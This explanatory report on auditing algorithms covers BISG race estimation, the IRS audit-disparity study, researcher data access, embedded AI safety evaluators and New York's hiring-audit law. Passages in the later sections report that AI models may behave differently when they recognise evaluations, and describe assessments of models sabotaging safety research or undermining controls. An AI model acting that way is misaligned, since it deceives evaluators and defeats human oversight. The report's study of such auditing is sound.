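The usual method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It combines census figures on how common a surname is in each racial group with figures on where each group lives:

P(race | surname, place) = P(surname | race) × P(place | race) × P(race) / (the same product, added up over all races)

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a certain taxpayer is Black. The figures here are invented but realistic.

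| | Black | Not Black |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the population | 12% | 88% |
| Share of the group with this surname | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Share of the group living in this neighbourhood | 8 per million | 2.5 per million |
| Product of the three | 3.84 per billion | 2.20 per billion |

The probability that the taxpayer is Black is 3.84 / (3.84 + 2.20), or 64%. The surname alone would give 35% and the neighbourhood alone 30%.

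The formula assumes that, within each race, a person's surname is unrelated to where they live. That is not quite true, since relatives often share a surname and live near each other. Elzayn and colleagues, who also used first names, still got fairly accurate probabilities, with an AUC of 0.90 when checked against the race people had reported on North Carolina voter records. But labelling everyone with a probability above 50% as Black would have missed 32% of Black taxpayers, and 35% of the people labelled Black would not have been Black.

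### How estimated race distorts a gap

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used BISG in a case that led to a $98 million fine against a car lender. Critics objected that the method seemed to exaggerate disparities, and Chen and colleagues show how this can happen.

In their example, two neighbourhoods each have 100 loan applicants. The richer one has 70 applicants from group A and 30 from group B, and the poorer one has 30 from A and 70 from B. The lender approves everyone in the richer neighbourhood and nobody in the poorer one, so the true approval rates are 70% for A and 30% for B, a gap of 40 points. An auditor who knows only the addresses and assigns everyone to their most likely group would count the whole richer neighbourhood as A and the whole poorer one as B, and so would measure a gap of 100 points.

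The auditor could instead weight each person by their probability of belonging to each group, counting every applicant in the richer neighbourhood as 0.7 of an A and 0.3 of a B. This gives the correct gap of 40 points, but only because the lender treats applicants from the same neighbourhood alike, whatever their group.

Suppose the lender also favours group A within each neighbourhood. It approves 80% of A and 60% of B in the richer neighbourhood, and 70% of A and 50% of B in the poorer one. The overall approval rates are then 74% and 56%.

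A third method is to plot these two rates against each neighbourhood's share of B (30% and 70%), draw a straight line through the two points, and extend it to 0% and 100%.

| Method | Approval rate, A | Approval rate, B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True membership | 77% | 53% | 24 points |
| Likeliest group | 74% | 56% | 18 points |
| Weighting by probability | 69% | 61% | 7 points |
| Straight line | 87.5% | 42.5% | 45 points |

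Weighting understates the gap because it gives neighbours from A and B the same approval rate, which hides the lender's preference for A. The straight line overstates the gap because it attributes the whole difference between the neighbourhoods to group membership, although part of it comes from income. Assigning people to their most likely group makes both errors, so its result can be too high or too low.

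The true gap lies between the weighted estimate and the straight-line estimate. Elzayn and colleagues proved that this is always so in large samples if the probabilities are accurate and two conditions hold:

- Among people with the same estimated probability of belonging to B, those who really do belong to B fare worse on average.
- Among people who belong to the same group, those with a higher estimated probability of belonging to B fare worse on average.

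If one condition holds and the other is reversed, both estimates are wrong in the same direction. In another example from Chen and colleagues, the lender approves B applicants more often than their A neighbours, but B still has a lower approval rate overall because more of its members live in the poorer neighbourhood. The true gap is 10 points, but weighting gives 18 and the straight line gives 115, which is impossible.

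Chen and colleagues also tested the first two methods on about 17 million US mortgage applications that included race. When the methods used only location, the most-likely-group method overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, while weighting understated them. Auditors often leave out people whose group is uncertain. When the researchers did this by requiring a probability above 90%, they excluded 63% of applicants.

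Names and addresses alone can't show whether the two conditions hold. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) shows that such data generally cannot determine the size of a disparity without further assumptions. Elzayn and colleagues considered assumption-free bounds on the disparity in the tax data, but the range was too wide to show even which group the IRS audited more.

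*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) gets a single estimate by assuming instead that surnames make no difference to the outcome among people of the same race who live in the same place and share other recorded characteristics. This assumption would fail if, for example, a landlord reacted to the surname itself.

### The study of US tax audits

Elzayn and colleagues used about 148 million tax returns for 2014, of which the IRS had audited about 780,000.

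| Estimate | Black taxpayers audited | Others audited | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting by probability | 1.24% | 0.43% | 2.9 |
| Straight line | 1.71% | 0.36% | 4.7 |

To check the two conditions, the researchers matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records. Both conditions held for taxpayers as a whole. After they reweighted this sample to resemble the US population, the gap based on self-reported race was 1.28 percentage points, within the estimated range of 0.81 to 1.34. Registered voters may differ from other taxpayers in ways that reweighting can't fix, but tests of the conditions in six other states gave similar results.

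Most of the disparity arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a benefit for low and middle earners. Black taxpayers claim it more often, and the IRS audits claimants more often than other people. This explains only part of the disparity, because the IRS also audited Black claimants 2.9 to 4.4 times as often as other claimants.

The estimates were less reliable for people who did not claim the credit. The researchers could not confirm the second condition for them, and the true gap in North Carolina was slightly above the national range.

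### The part played by the selection algorithm

An automated program called the Dependent Database chose about three quarters of the EITC returns that the IRS audited. To find out why it selected so many Black taxpayers, the researchers needed to know which returns contained errors, including returns the program had not selected. They used nearly 72,000 audits from 2010 to 2014 that the IRS had assigned at random for research, because random selection avoids the selective labels problem.

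They used the EITC claims in that sample to simulate several rules for choosing 1.45% of claimants to audit, the same share as the IRS audited. Some of the rules used the true errors, which no agency knows in advance, and others used a model's predictions.

| Selection rule | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 2.99% | 1.04% |
| Largest overclaimed credits, predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% |
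| Largest overclaimed credits, true | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Most underreported tax, predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Most underreported tax, true | 0.74% | 1.63% |

Changing the target reversed the disparity, much as it changed who got extra care in the hospital study by Obermeyer and colleagues. The IRS keeps its exact method secret, but government documents describe the Dependent Database as a search for people who do not qualify for credits. The simulated rule designed to find such people also came closest to the actual audit rates.

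The largest amounts of underreported tax came mainly from people who hid business income, and these people were disproportionately non-Black. Overclaimed credits often involve a child the taxpayer was not entitled to claim. This error appeared on about 27% of Black claimants' returns and 16% of other claimants' returns. The rules may contribute to the difference because they prevent people from claiming an unmarried partner's child, even if they help support the child, and marriage rates are lower among Black Americans.

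Inaccurate predictions widened the gap. If the IRS had known exactly who had overclaimed credits, it would have audited 2.31% of Black claimants, compared with 2.84% under the prediction model. One possible reason is that the birth records the IRS uses to check claims were more likely to lack the father's details if the taxpayer was Black.

Searching for all underreported tax would make each audit more expensive. Staff time costs about $23 for an ordinary EITC return and $370 for one with substantial business income. But the average underreported tax per selected return would rise from about $6,000 to $10,200, an increase far larger than the extra cost.

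### The tax agency's response

In a May 2023 letter to the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee, IRS Commissioner Daniel Werfel said the agency's initial findings supported the conclusion that Black taxpayers may face higher audit rates. He warned of "substantial uncertainty" in any estimate by race. In September, the IRS (2023) wrote that its internal work had confirmed the study's general findings. It promised far fewer audits of the EITC and similar credits. It also changed how its risk scores use information about where children live and began testing two other selection methods.

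TIGTA's *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by the inspector general who oversees the IRS, confirms the cut but concludes that the agency still needed to define its process for reducing the racial disparity. The cut alone may not make selection fairer. If the IRS halved audits of both Black and other claimants, the gap in percentage points would halve, but Black claimants would still be about three times as likely to be audited.

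The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found another possible source of bias. FedScoop reports that some of the Dependent Database's risk scores differed by sex and that the IRS had not updated them since 2001.

### Ways to get the real data

The most direct alternative is to ask people which group they belong to, preferably before the decision, because people who have been refused may be less willing to answer. Suppose a lender refuses 200 of 1,000 applicants from group A and 400 of 1,000 from group B. If a quarter of the refused B applicants and half of everyone else answer a later survey, it would show refusal rates of 20% for A and 25% for B. The measured gap would be 5 points, when the true gap is 20.

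Another option is to link the log to census records. Researchers have done this with US tax data for other purposes, but Elzayn and colleagues say legal and institutional barriers currently limit the use of such links to study tax audits.

A trusted third party can hold the sensitive data, match it to the log and release only totals for each group. The tax study used a similar arrangement for its North Carolina check, in which Treasury economists matched the records behind a firewall and gave the other researchers anonymised results. Very small groups still need protection, because a total for three people can reveal something about each of them.

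Auditors can also recruit testers and ask them which groups they belong to, as in the housing studies. The results show how a system treats the testers, but they may not match the error rates among its ordinary users. Surveys and testers are especially useful for disability, which is hard to infer from a surname and address.

### What EU law allows

EU data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnicity, religion and health but not sex. The AI Act originally made an exception that let providers of high-risk AI systems process such data to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since July 2026, moves this exception to a new Article 4a and extends it to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI.

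The processing must be exceptional and strictly necessary, and it must meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough.
- The organisation limits reuse of the data and applies up-to-date security and privacy measures, such as replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, under confidentiality rules.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
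- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why the processing was necessary.

Read literally, the ban on access by other parties would prevent a company from giving the data to an outside auditor, who might then have to rely on the company to run the test. The deletion rule could also make it harder to repeat a test after a software update. The extended permission explicitly creates no duty to look for bias, so an organisation can still choose not to test for it.

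The privacy objection is that a file of people's ethnicities or disabilities could leak or help someone discriminate against them. In January 2026, EU data protection authorities listed this use of sensitive data among their key concerns about the proposed amendment, according to the legal commentary publisher Mondaq. The final text partly addresses these concerns by applying the original safeguards to everyone who uses the exception. Not collecting the data also carries a risk, since the IRS's lack of race data did not prevent the disparity and made it harder to detect.

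### Checking AI-assigned labels by hand

Auditors can also use a language model to label people from text, for example by finding job applications that mention a disability. If the model mislabels people with some outcomes more often than people with others, the measured gap will be wrong, and labeling more records won't correct it.

In *Who Is the Regression About?*, Farahat (2026) studied this problem with labels for jobs rather than people. A language model labelled 35,618 LinkedIn job postings as remote or not. It rarely labelled an office job as remote, but it missed 55% of the remote jobs. The remote jobs it missed paid about 8% more than those it found, because better-paid jobs tended to have longer postings that mentioned remote work only once. Based on the model's labels, remote jobs appeared to pay about 9% more than similar office jobs, but after correction the difference was about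 15%.

The correction requires people to check a small sample of records by hand, including some that the model did not flag. Suppose a model flags 1,000 of 10,000 job applications as mentioning a disability, and the employer rejected 30% of those. The auditor checks 100 of the flagged applications and finds that all 100 mention a disability. In a random sample of 300 of the other 9,000, the auditor finds 10 that mention a disability, and the employer rejected 6 of those 10.

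Each of those 10 stands for 30 applications, so the model missed about 300, and the employer rejected about 180 of them. The corrected rejection rate is (300 + 180) / 1,300, or 37% instead of 30%. An auditor who had checked only the flagged applications would have thought the labels were perfect. The correction depends on just 10 missed applications, so the 37% is uncertain, and the auditor should check more unflagged applications.

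The people checking the labels should not see the outcome. In Farahat's study, a reader who could see the salaries seemed more inclined to label well-paid jobs as remote, although the evidence was not conclusive.

Hand-checking works only if the record contains the right answer. A reader can see whether an application mentions a disability, but can't tell a taxpayer's race from a name. To correct estimates based on names, an auditor needs self-reported race for at least a sample of people, as Elzayn and colleagues had in North Carolina.

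## How do auditors get the evidence, and can they trust it?

ProPublica could audit COMPAS because a Florida county used it, and Florida's public records law applies to counties. Most AI systems belong to private companies, which such laws do not cover. To audit those systems, an outsider has to collect evidence independently, persuade the company to share it, or find someone who can force the company to.

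### Collecting evidence without the company's help

Public records requests suit outcome audits well because they can produce records of real decisions about people. But an agency can release only what it has kept. Roseville, for example, deletes its cameras' reads after 60 days. Many records laws also let agencies withhold a vendor's trade secrets.

Test accounts give the auditor more control. In *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*, Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2015) ran simulated web users that differed only in the gender chosen in Google's ad settings. Google showed a coaching service's advert for executive jobs paying over $200,000 to the "men" 1,852 times and to the "women" 318 times. The gender setting must have caused the gap, because the simulated users were otherwise alike. The test could not show whether Google's software, the advertiser's instructions or rival advertisers'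 bids were responsible. Simulated users also have no careers, so the auditor has no outcomes to compare with the adverts.

Scraping, the automatic copying of web pages, covers far more cases. For *Investigating the Impact of Gender on Rank in Resume Search Engines*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2018) copied the ranked lists of about 855,000 candidates that three job sites show to recruiters. Women ranked slightly lower than men with the same visible qualifications. The researchers had to guess gender from first names, and the pages did not show whom the recruiters hired.

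Neither method works well for personalised content, because each user sees something different. For their Ad Observatory project, researchers at New York University therefore asked volunteers to donate data through a browser extension, which copied the political adverts Facebook showed them and Facebook's explanation of why they were targeted. Facebook's public archive of political adverts did not include those targeting details. Donated data come only from people who chose to take part, so they are better for showing that something happens than for estimating how often.

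### Computer-misuse law and terms of service

Fake accounts and scraping usually break a website's terms of service. In the United States, researchers long feared that this was also a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 law against accessing a computer without authorisation. Farley and Lansang (2025), in *AI Auditing*, quote an auditor who scrapes data as saying that the "biggest barrier is probably legal".

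Christian Sandvig, whose 2014 paper brought audit studies to software, challenged the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in court with several colleagues. Two of them wanted to create fake profiles on job sites to test for discrimination. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal district court in Washington, D.C., ruled that breaking a public website's terms of service would not by itself violate the Act. Other courts do not have to follow that ruling.

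A year later, the Supreme Court narrowed the Act nationwide in *Van Buren v. United States*. A Georgia police sergeant had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database. The Court held that he had not broken this law because he was entitled to use the database, even though he used it for an improper purpose. Under the majority's reading, a person either is or is not entitled to access a system. The Court left open whether a contract term can remove that entitlement or whether that takes a technical barrier, such as a password.

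In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors that fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites do not on their own justify charges. A later administration could withdraw this policy, but together with the two rulings it makes prosecution of an ordinary bias test unlikely.

A company can still sue for breach of contract. The data firm hiQ persuaded an appeals court in 2022 that scraping public LinkedIn pages probably did not violate the Act. Later that year a lower court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ agreed to a $500,000 judgment against it. A university team could not easily pay that much.

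In August 2021 Facebook disabled the NYU researchers' accounts, which it could do without suing them. This also cut off their access to its advert archive and to CrowdTangle, its tool for tracking public posts. Facebook said the researchers' extension endangered users' privacy and cited its privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission. An FTC official replied that the settlement allowed Facebook to make exceptions for good-faith research. The reply weakened Facebook's justification but did not oblige it to restore the accounts.

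### The EU's right of access

The European Union has gone further than the United States by giving some researchers a legal right to data. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act creates two kinds of access to data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

The first is access to data that anybody can see on the platform, such as public posts and their view counts. The European Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and preliminarily found in July 2024 that X had broken the Act, partly by restricting this access. In October 2025 it preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made such access too burdensome, and in December it fined X €120 million for several breaches, including obstructing researchers. X's terms of service had forbidden eligible researchers to scrape public data, so in the EU a platform's terms can be evidence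 against it.

The second is access to internal data, which a researcher requests from a national regulator. If the regulator approves the project, it orders the platform to provide the data. The platform can ask for changes if disclosure would endanger security or trade secrets, but it must propose another way to supply what the research needs. Applications opened on 29 October 2025, and regulators have 80 working days to decide, so the first decisions were not due until about the end of February 2026. Few studies could have gone from approval to publication since then.

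Article 40 also does not cover most of the systems in earlier sections, including hospital models, lenders' scores and police cameras. Research on the platforms it does cover must concern risks to society across the EU. Applicants for internal data must belong to a research organisation, which excludes most journalists and commercial auditors.

### Trade secrets and court orders

A court can order disclosure from anyone in a lawsuit, but the person bringing the case usually has to show why the evidence matters before seeing it. In 2016 a federal judge in New York made the city's crime laboratory show a defence expert the source code of its DNA-matching program. The expert found that the program discarded some data in a way its users might not have known about. A protective order kept the code confidential until 2017, when the judge lifted the order at ProPublica's request. Other defendants'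 experts could then examine the code too.

Source code can reveal a fault like this one but not how often it led to a wrong answer. The expert would have needed DNA mixtures with known contributors to measure that.

Trade secrecy causes particular trouble in US employment discrimination cases. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) describes the three steps these cases usually follow. First, the claimant shows that a hiring model favours one group. The employer then shows that the model serves a business need. Finally, the claimant has to prove that a less discriminatory model would have served that need about as well. Proving this seems to require building a rival model, but the developer can withhold its model or training data as trade secrets.

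Cen and colleagues propose a proof that requires fewer resources. The claimant trains as few as seven small models on a sample of the developer's data, giving each a different balance between accuracy and equal selection rates. A formula then estimates the best balance that a model as large as the employer's could achieve. If the employer's model falls well short of that estimate, a fairer alternative probably exists.

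The developer would have to disclose only a small data sample and the approximate sizes of the model and its training data. A judge may find that easier to order than disclosure of the model itself. The method has worked on synthetic data so far, and it handles only one measure of fairness, the gap in selection rates.

### Why supplied data need checking

Companies sometimes share data voluntarily, which can give researchers more cases than any outside method. Facebook did so through Social Science One, a partnership with academics who study misinformation. The dataset was supposed to describe how all US users interacted with links on the site. In September 2021 Facebook admitted that it had left out about half of those users and apologised for what it called a technical error.

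The missing users were those whose political leanings Facebook could not detect, so the error was not random. Suppose half of a platform's users are politically active and 2% of the links they see are false, compared with 0.4% for everyone else. If both halves see the same number of links, the overall rate is 1.2%, but a dataset of only the active users gives 2%.

Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino noticed the problem when he compared the dataset with a report Facebook had published on its most widely viewed content. Both sources came from Facebook, but the error affected only one of them. If the same users had been missing from both, the totals would have agreed.

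A better check uses a record that the company does not control. Suppose a lender gives an auditor a log of 10,000 decisions, 1,000 of them refusals. The auditor also asks applicants to send their decision letters and receives 400 approvals and 100 refusals. The log contains all 400 approvals but only 80 of the 100 refusals.

If the log is missing a fifth of all refusals, the lender made about 1,250 of them, and its refusal rate was about 12% instead of 10%. With only 100 refusal letters, the 95% interval runs from roughly 1,140 to 1,390 refusals. The letters alone would have given a refusal rate of 20%, because refused applicants were more likely to reply. The matching corrects for that if refused applicants missing from the log were as likely to reply as those recorded in it.

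A mismatch does not show why the records are missing. The lender may have hidden them, or a software update may have lost them. Either way, the auditor should not publish an error rate from the log until the lender has explained the gap.

### Systems that behave differently during an audit

Complete records can still mislead if the system performed better than usual while they were being made. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised official emissions tests and lowered emissions during them, so the cars passed in the laboratory for years. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the higher emissions on the road by fitting three diesel cars with portable instruments and driving them on ordinary roads.

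Two of the cars were Volkswagens. Both met the US limit for nitrogen oxides on a standard laboratory test, but on the road one emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed within the limit on the road. This made it much less likely that the Volkswagens exceeded the limit only because hills and traffic make any engine dirtier than the laboratory test does. The team published its results in 2014. Regulators repeated the tests and pressed Volkswagen for an explanation, and in September 2015 the company admitted what its software did.

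AI models can also behave differently when tested, even if nobody programmed them to. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI, which found that a model's awareness of evaluation and oversight affects its behaviour. A good result in a test the model recognises is therefore weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use.

The defence, as with cars, is to compare the system's behaviour in the test with its behaviour in ordinary work, using records from a source that the test could not have influenced. For a public chatbot, donated conversations can provide these records. For a model that a company uses only internally, the records are in the company's own logs, which an outsider can see only by invitation.

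### Evaluators inside AI companies

Several AI companies issued such invitations in late 2026. Their evaluators mainly assess the risk of catastrophic harm rather than error rates, but they depend on internal records as outcome auditors do.

In October, Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, company equipment, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment team. Anthropic argues in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Outsiders who have seen the evidence can instead publish their conclusions and reasons.

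The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, describes the three levels of access that Anthropic offers.

| Level | What the evaluator sees | What the evaluator can publish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whatever Anthropic decides a narrow study needs | Only what Anthropic approves |
| 2 | More than at level 1 | Anything, except that Anthropic can remove information in agreed categories; the evaluator can say whether the removals were justified |
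| 3 (METR) | About as much as staff see, including how training and safeguards work | Much the same as at level 2 |

Even at level 3, METR does not normally see customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. Anthropic says architecture is rarely relevant to risk and would be damaging if leaked, since METR also works with Anthropic's competitors. Anthropic cannot veto a report, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) points out that Anthropic decides whether a passage belongs to a category that can be removed.

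METR's reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report show that inside access can change an auditor's assessment. METR compared the public version with a private one that contained real examples of worrying model behaviour and of how the company's monitoring had responded. After reading the private version, METR thought that two routes to sabotage of safety research were riskier, and the monitoring weaker, than the public version suggested. It still agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but credited this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to the safeguards. Under older terms that METR had agreed to, Anthropic could have vetoed that review, but according to 春夏冬 it removed nothing.

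The two versions also differed on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version put the effect at "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's main indicators. The public wording was strictly true of that number, but most readers would have imagined a lower one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

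METR also made its own estimate of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff, equivalent to two and a half people working full time, spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. They concluded that the rate had probably about doubled, though 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate would not have surprised them.

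Readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind that figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from this report, a broader right than the one it announced in October. Anthropic said it wanted to keep confidential information from speeding up other AI developers.

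Research speed is commercially sensitive, which probably explains some of the secrecy. Earlier in the year, METR had assessed the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that no company removed anything important to the report's conclusions, except where noted.

METR negotiated the right to say when Anthropic removed something and whether a conclusion depended on the removed material. Otherwise, readers of the November report could not have known how much was missing. Eticas had no comparable protection when the government that commissioned its child-welfare audit kept the report private.

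### OpenAI's four assessors

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access. On 16 November the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than Altman had promised.

Under the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication. The projects are short. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of whether OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception. Apollo planned to send six people for four months to find out whether models try to undermine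 their own alignment or OpenAI's controls.

Apollo and OpenAI soon disagreed about the scope of Apollo's project. In early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the assessment to cover "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. If Meinke is right, the limits matter because a model that behaves well in one part of training may not do so elsewhere. Researchers quoted in EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) said the restrictions could leave Apollo unable to reach a definite finding.

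If either side published the agreement, it would help settle who is right. The public knows about the dispute only because Apollo had insisted on the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work.

### Independence and depth of access

An evaluator who depends on a company's goodwill has a reason to be lenient. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, partly because it is too small for the job. METR has also acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees, and an accountant with such ties might have to decline the audit.

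Gyges's most serious point is that Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its examiners.

METR has some financial independence. It says it is funded by donations, and it took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, although it accepted free use of Anthropic's models. Its published disagreements with Anthropic are better evidence of independence, since an evaluator too close to the company would have been unlikely to write that safeguards were not the main reason for the low risk. Readers still cannot know what METR chose to leave out, and neither review challenged Anthropic's overall conclusion that catastrophic risk was low.

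Anthropic pays Accenture, another of its evaluators, directly for its work, which is a more conventional arrangement. Anthropic says it would prefer money from governments or a pooled fund, but neither source exists yet.

Experience in other industries suggests that audits are less reliable when the audited company chooses and pays the auditor. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) lists this arrangement among the familiar ways that audits go wrong. The best evidence comes from an experiment on factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles. When the researchers had the same plants measured again, 59% exceeded it.

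For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant, and the plants went on to pollute less. Because the researchers made all these changes together, the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement was due to payment and how much to the fear of a recheck.

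Rechecking an audit is harder in an AI company than it was in Gujarat, where a second team could return to the same chimney. A second evaluator would need the same access and confidential data as the first. Anthropic says it wants several evaluators at level 3, each publishing its own analysis. If they worked separately, readers could see from their disagreements how much the conclusions depend on judgement.

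In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that private access can be enough. Accountants check standard claims by settled methods, but there are none yet for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control. Cotra therefore wants companies to publish the evidence so that other researchers can argue about it and develop standards. This view is supported by METR's November report, according to which much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

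Companies have a stronger case for withholding details that would help an attacker than for withholding figures that would only help competitors. They could publish some of those figures after a delay, once the figures have lost most of their commercial value.

The NYU team didn't need anyone's permission to publish, but it saw only the adverts its volunteers saw. Deep access to a company matters most when auditors are studying something that never leaves it, such as training or internal monitoring. When a product affects the public, an auditor can often learn more from a modest sample of real outcomes than from access inside the company, and the developer cannot withdraw that sample.

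More companies may soon have to choose auditors. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, AI companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks OpenAI's programme plausibly meets that commitment, but not Altman's earlier pledge. If each signatory picks and pays its own auditor, the arrangement will resemble the one in Gujarat before the experiment.

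## Do audits required by law measure what actually happens?

Since July 2023, employers in New York City have needed an independent bias audit before using certain kinds of hiring software. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes the city's Local Law 144 as the first law in the world to require companies to conduct and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms. Employers covered by the law must hire an auditor, whereas AI companies can choose whether to give evaluators access.

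The audit must be less than a year old. The employer must post a summary on its website and tell applicants that it uses the software. Fines run up to $1,500 per violation per day, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). But the law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the software unless someone brings a case under separate anti-discrimination laws.

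### The impact ratio

The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the most selected group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply for a job and the software advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 50% and 40%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8, the minimum that satisfies the four-fifths rule.

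The ratio doesn't depend on whether the software advanced the right people. Suppose half the men and half the women in this example could do the job well. The table compares two invented tools with a coin toss.

| | Tool A | Tool B | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men advanced | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Women advanced | 40 | 40 | 50 |
| Qualified men rejected | 5 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| Qualified women rejected | 14 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
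| Women's impact ratio | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

Tool B rejects more than twice as many qualified women as tool A, but both have the same impact ratio. The coin toss has a perfect ratio even though it is useless for hiring. A real auditor can't fill in the two rows about qualified applicants, because rejected applicants never get to do the job. Without those rows, the auditor can't report false positive or false negative rates.

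Some tools give each applicant a score and leave the employer to choose the threshold. For these, the audit reports the share of each group that scored above the median, but few employers use the median as their threshold. If 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply and 500 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is 1. If the employer then interviews only the top 200 scorers, 140 men and 60 women, the impact ratio for interviews is 60 / 140, or 0.43.

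In federal employment law, a low impact ratio is only the start of an inquiry. The next question is whether the screening tool measures "what the job requires", as Burrows (2026) puts it in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. Burrows, a former chair of the federal agency that enforces these laws, warns that the Trump administration is attacking this part of the law. Local Law 144 does not address whether a tool measures what the job requires.

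### Employers decide whether the law covers them

The law covers software that "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, software does this when the employer relies only on its output, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human decision. An employer that rejects everyone who scores below 60 therefore needs an audit, but another employer using the same product doesn't need one if it shows recruiters the score and tells them to give it no more weight than the CV.

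Each employer decides for itself whether its software fits the law's definition, and doesn't have to publish that decision. Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found that about 5% had posted an audit. The others may have broken the law, used no such software, or decided that their software fell outside the definition. Outsiders can't tell which, a situation the researchers call "null compliance".

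Because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, the published audits are a self-selected sample. Suppose 100 employers use hiring software and 20 of them have an impact ratio below 0.8. If half of the other 80 decide that the law covers them, but only 2 of the 20 do, the public sees 42 audits, and about 5% of them show a low ratio, compared with 20% of all 100 employers.

The early published figures looked good. In the 13 distinct audit reports that Wright and colleagues collected, 96% of the 386 impact ratios were above 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues later looked at more audits and found that 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8. These findings are compatible because the 96% is a share of ratios and the 53% is a share of audits. The first 13 reports averaged about 30 ratios each. If each ratio independently had a 4% chance of falling below 0.8, about 71% of reports that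 size would contain at least one ratio below 0.8.

Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that the law has led some employers to shy away from these tools, even without enforcement. Whether applicants benefit depends on how fairly recruiters screen them without the software.

### What the published audits leave out

Gerchick and colleagues tried to find every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. This took hundreds of hours, because the city keeps no public collection and some employers replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, posted by 31 organisations.

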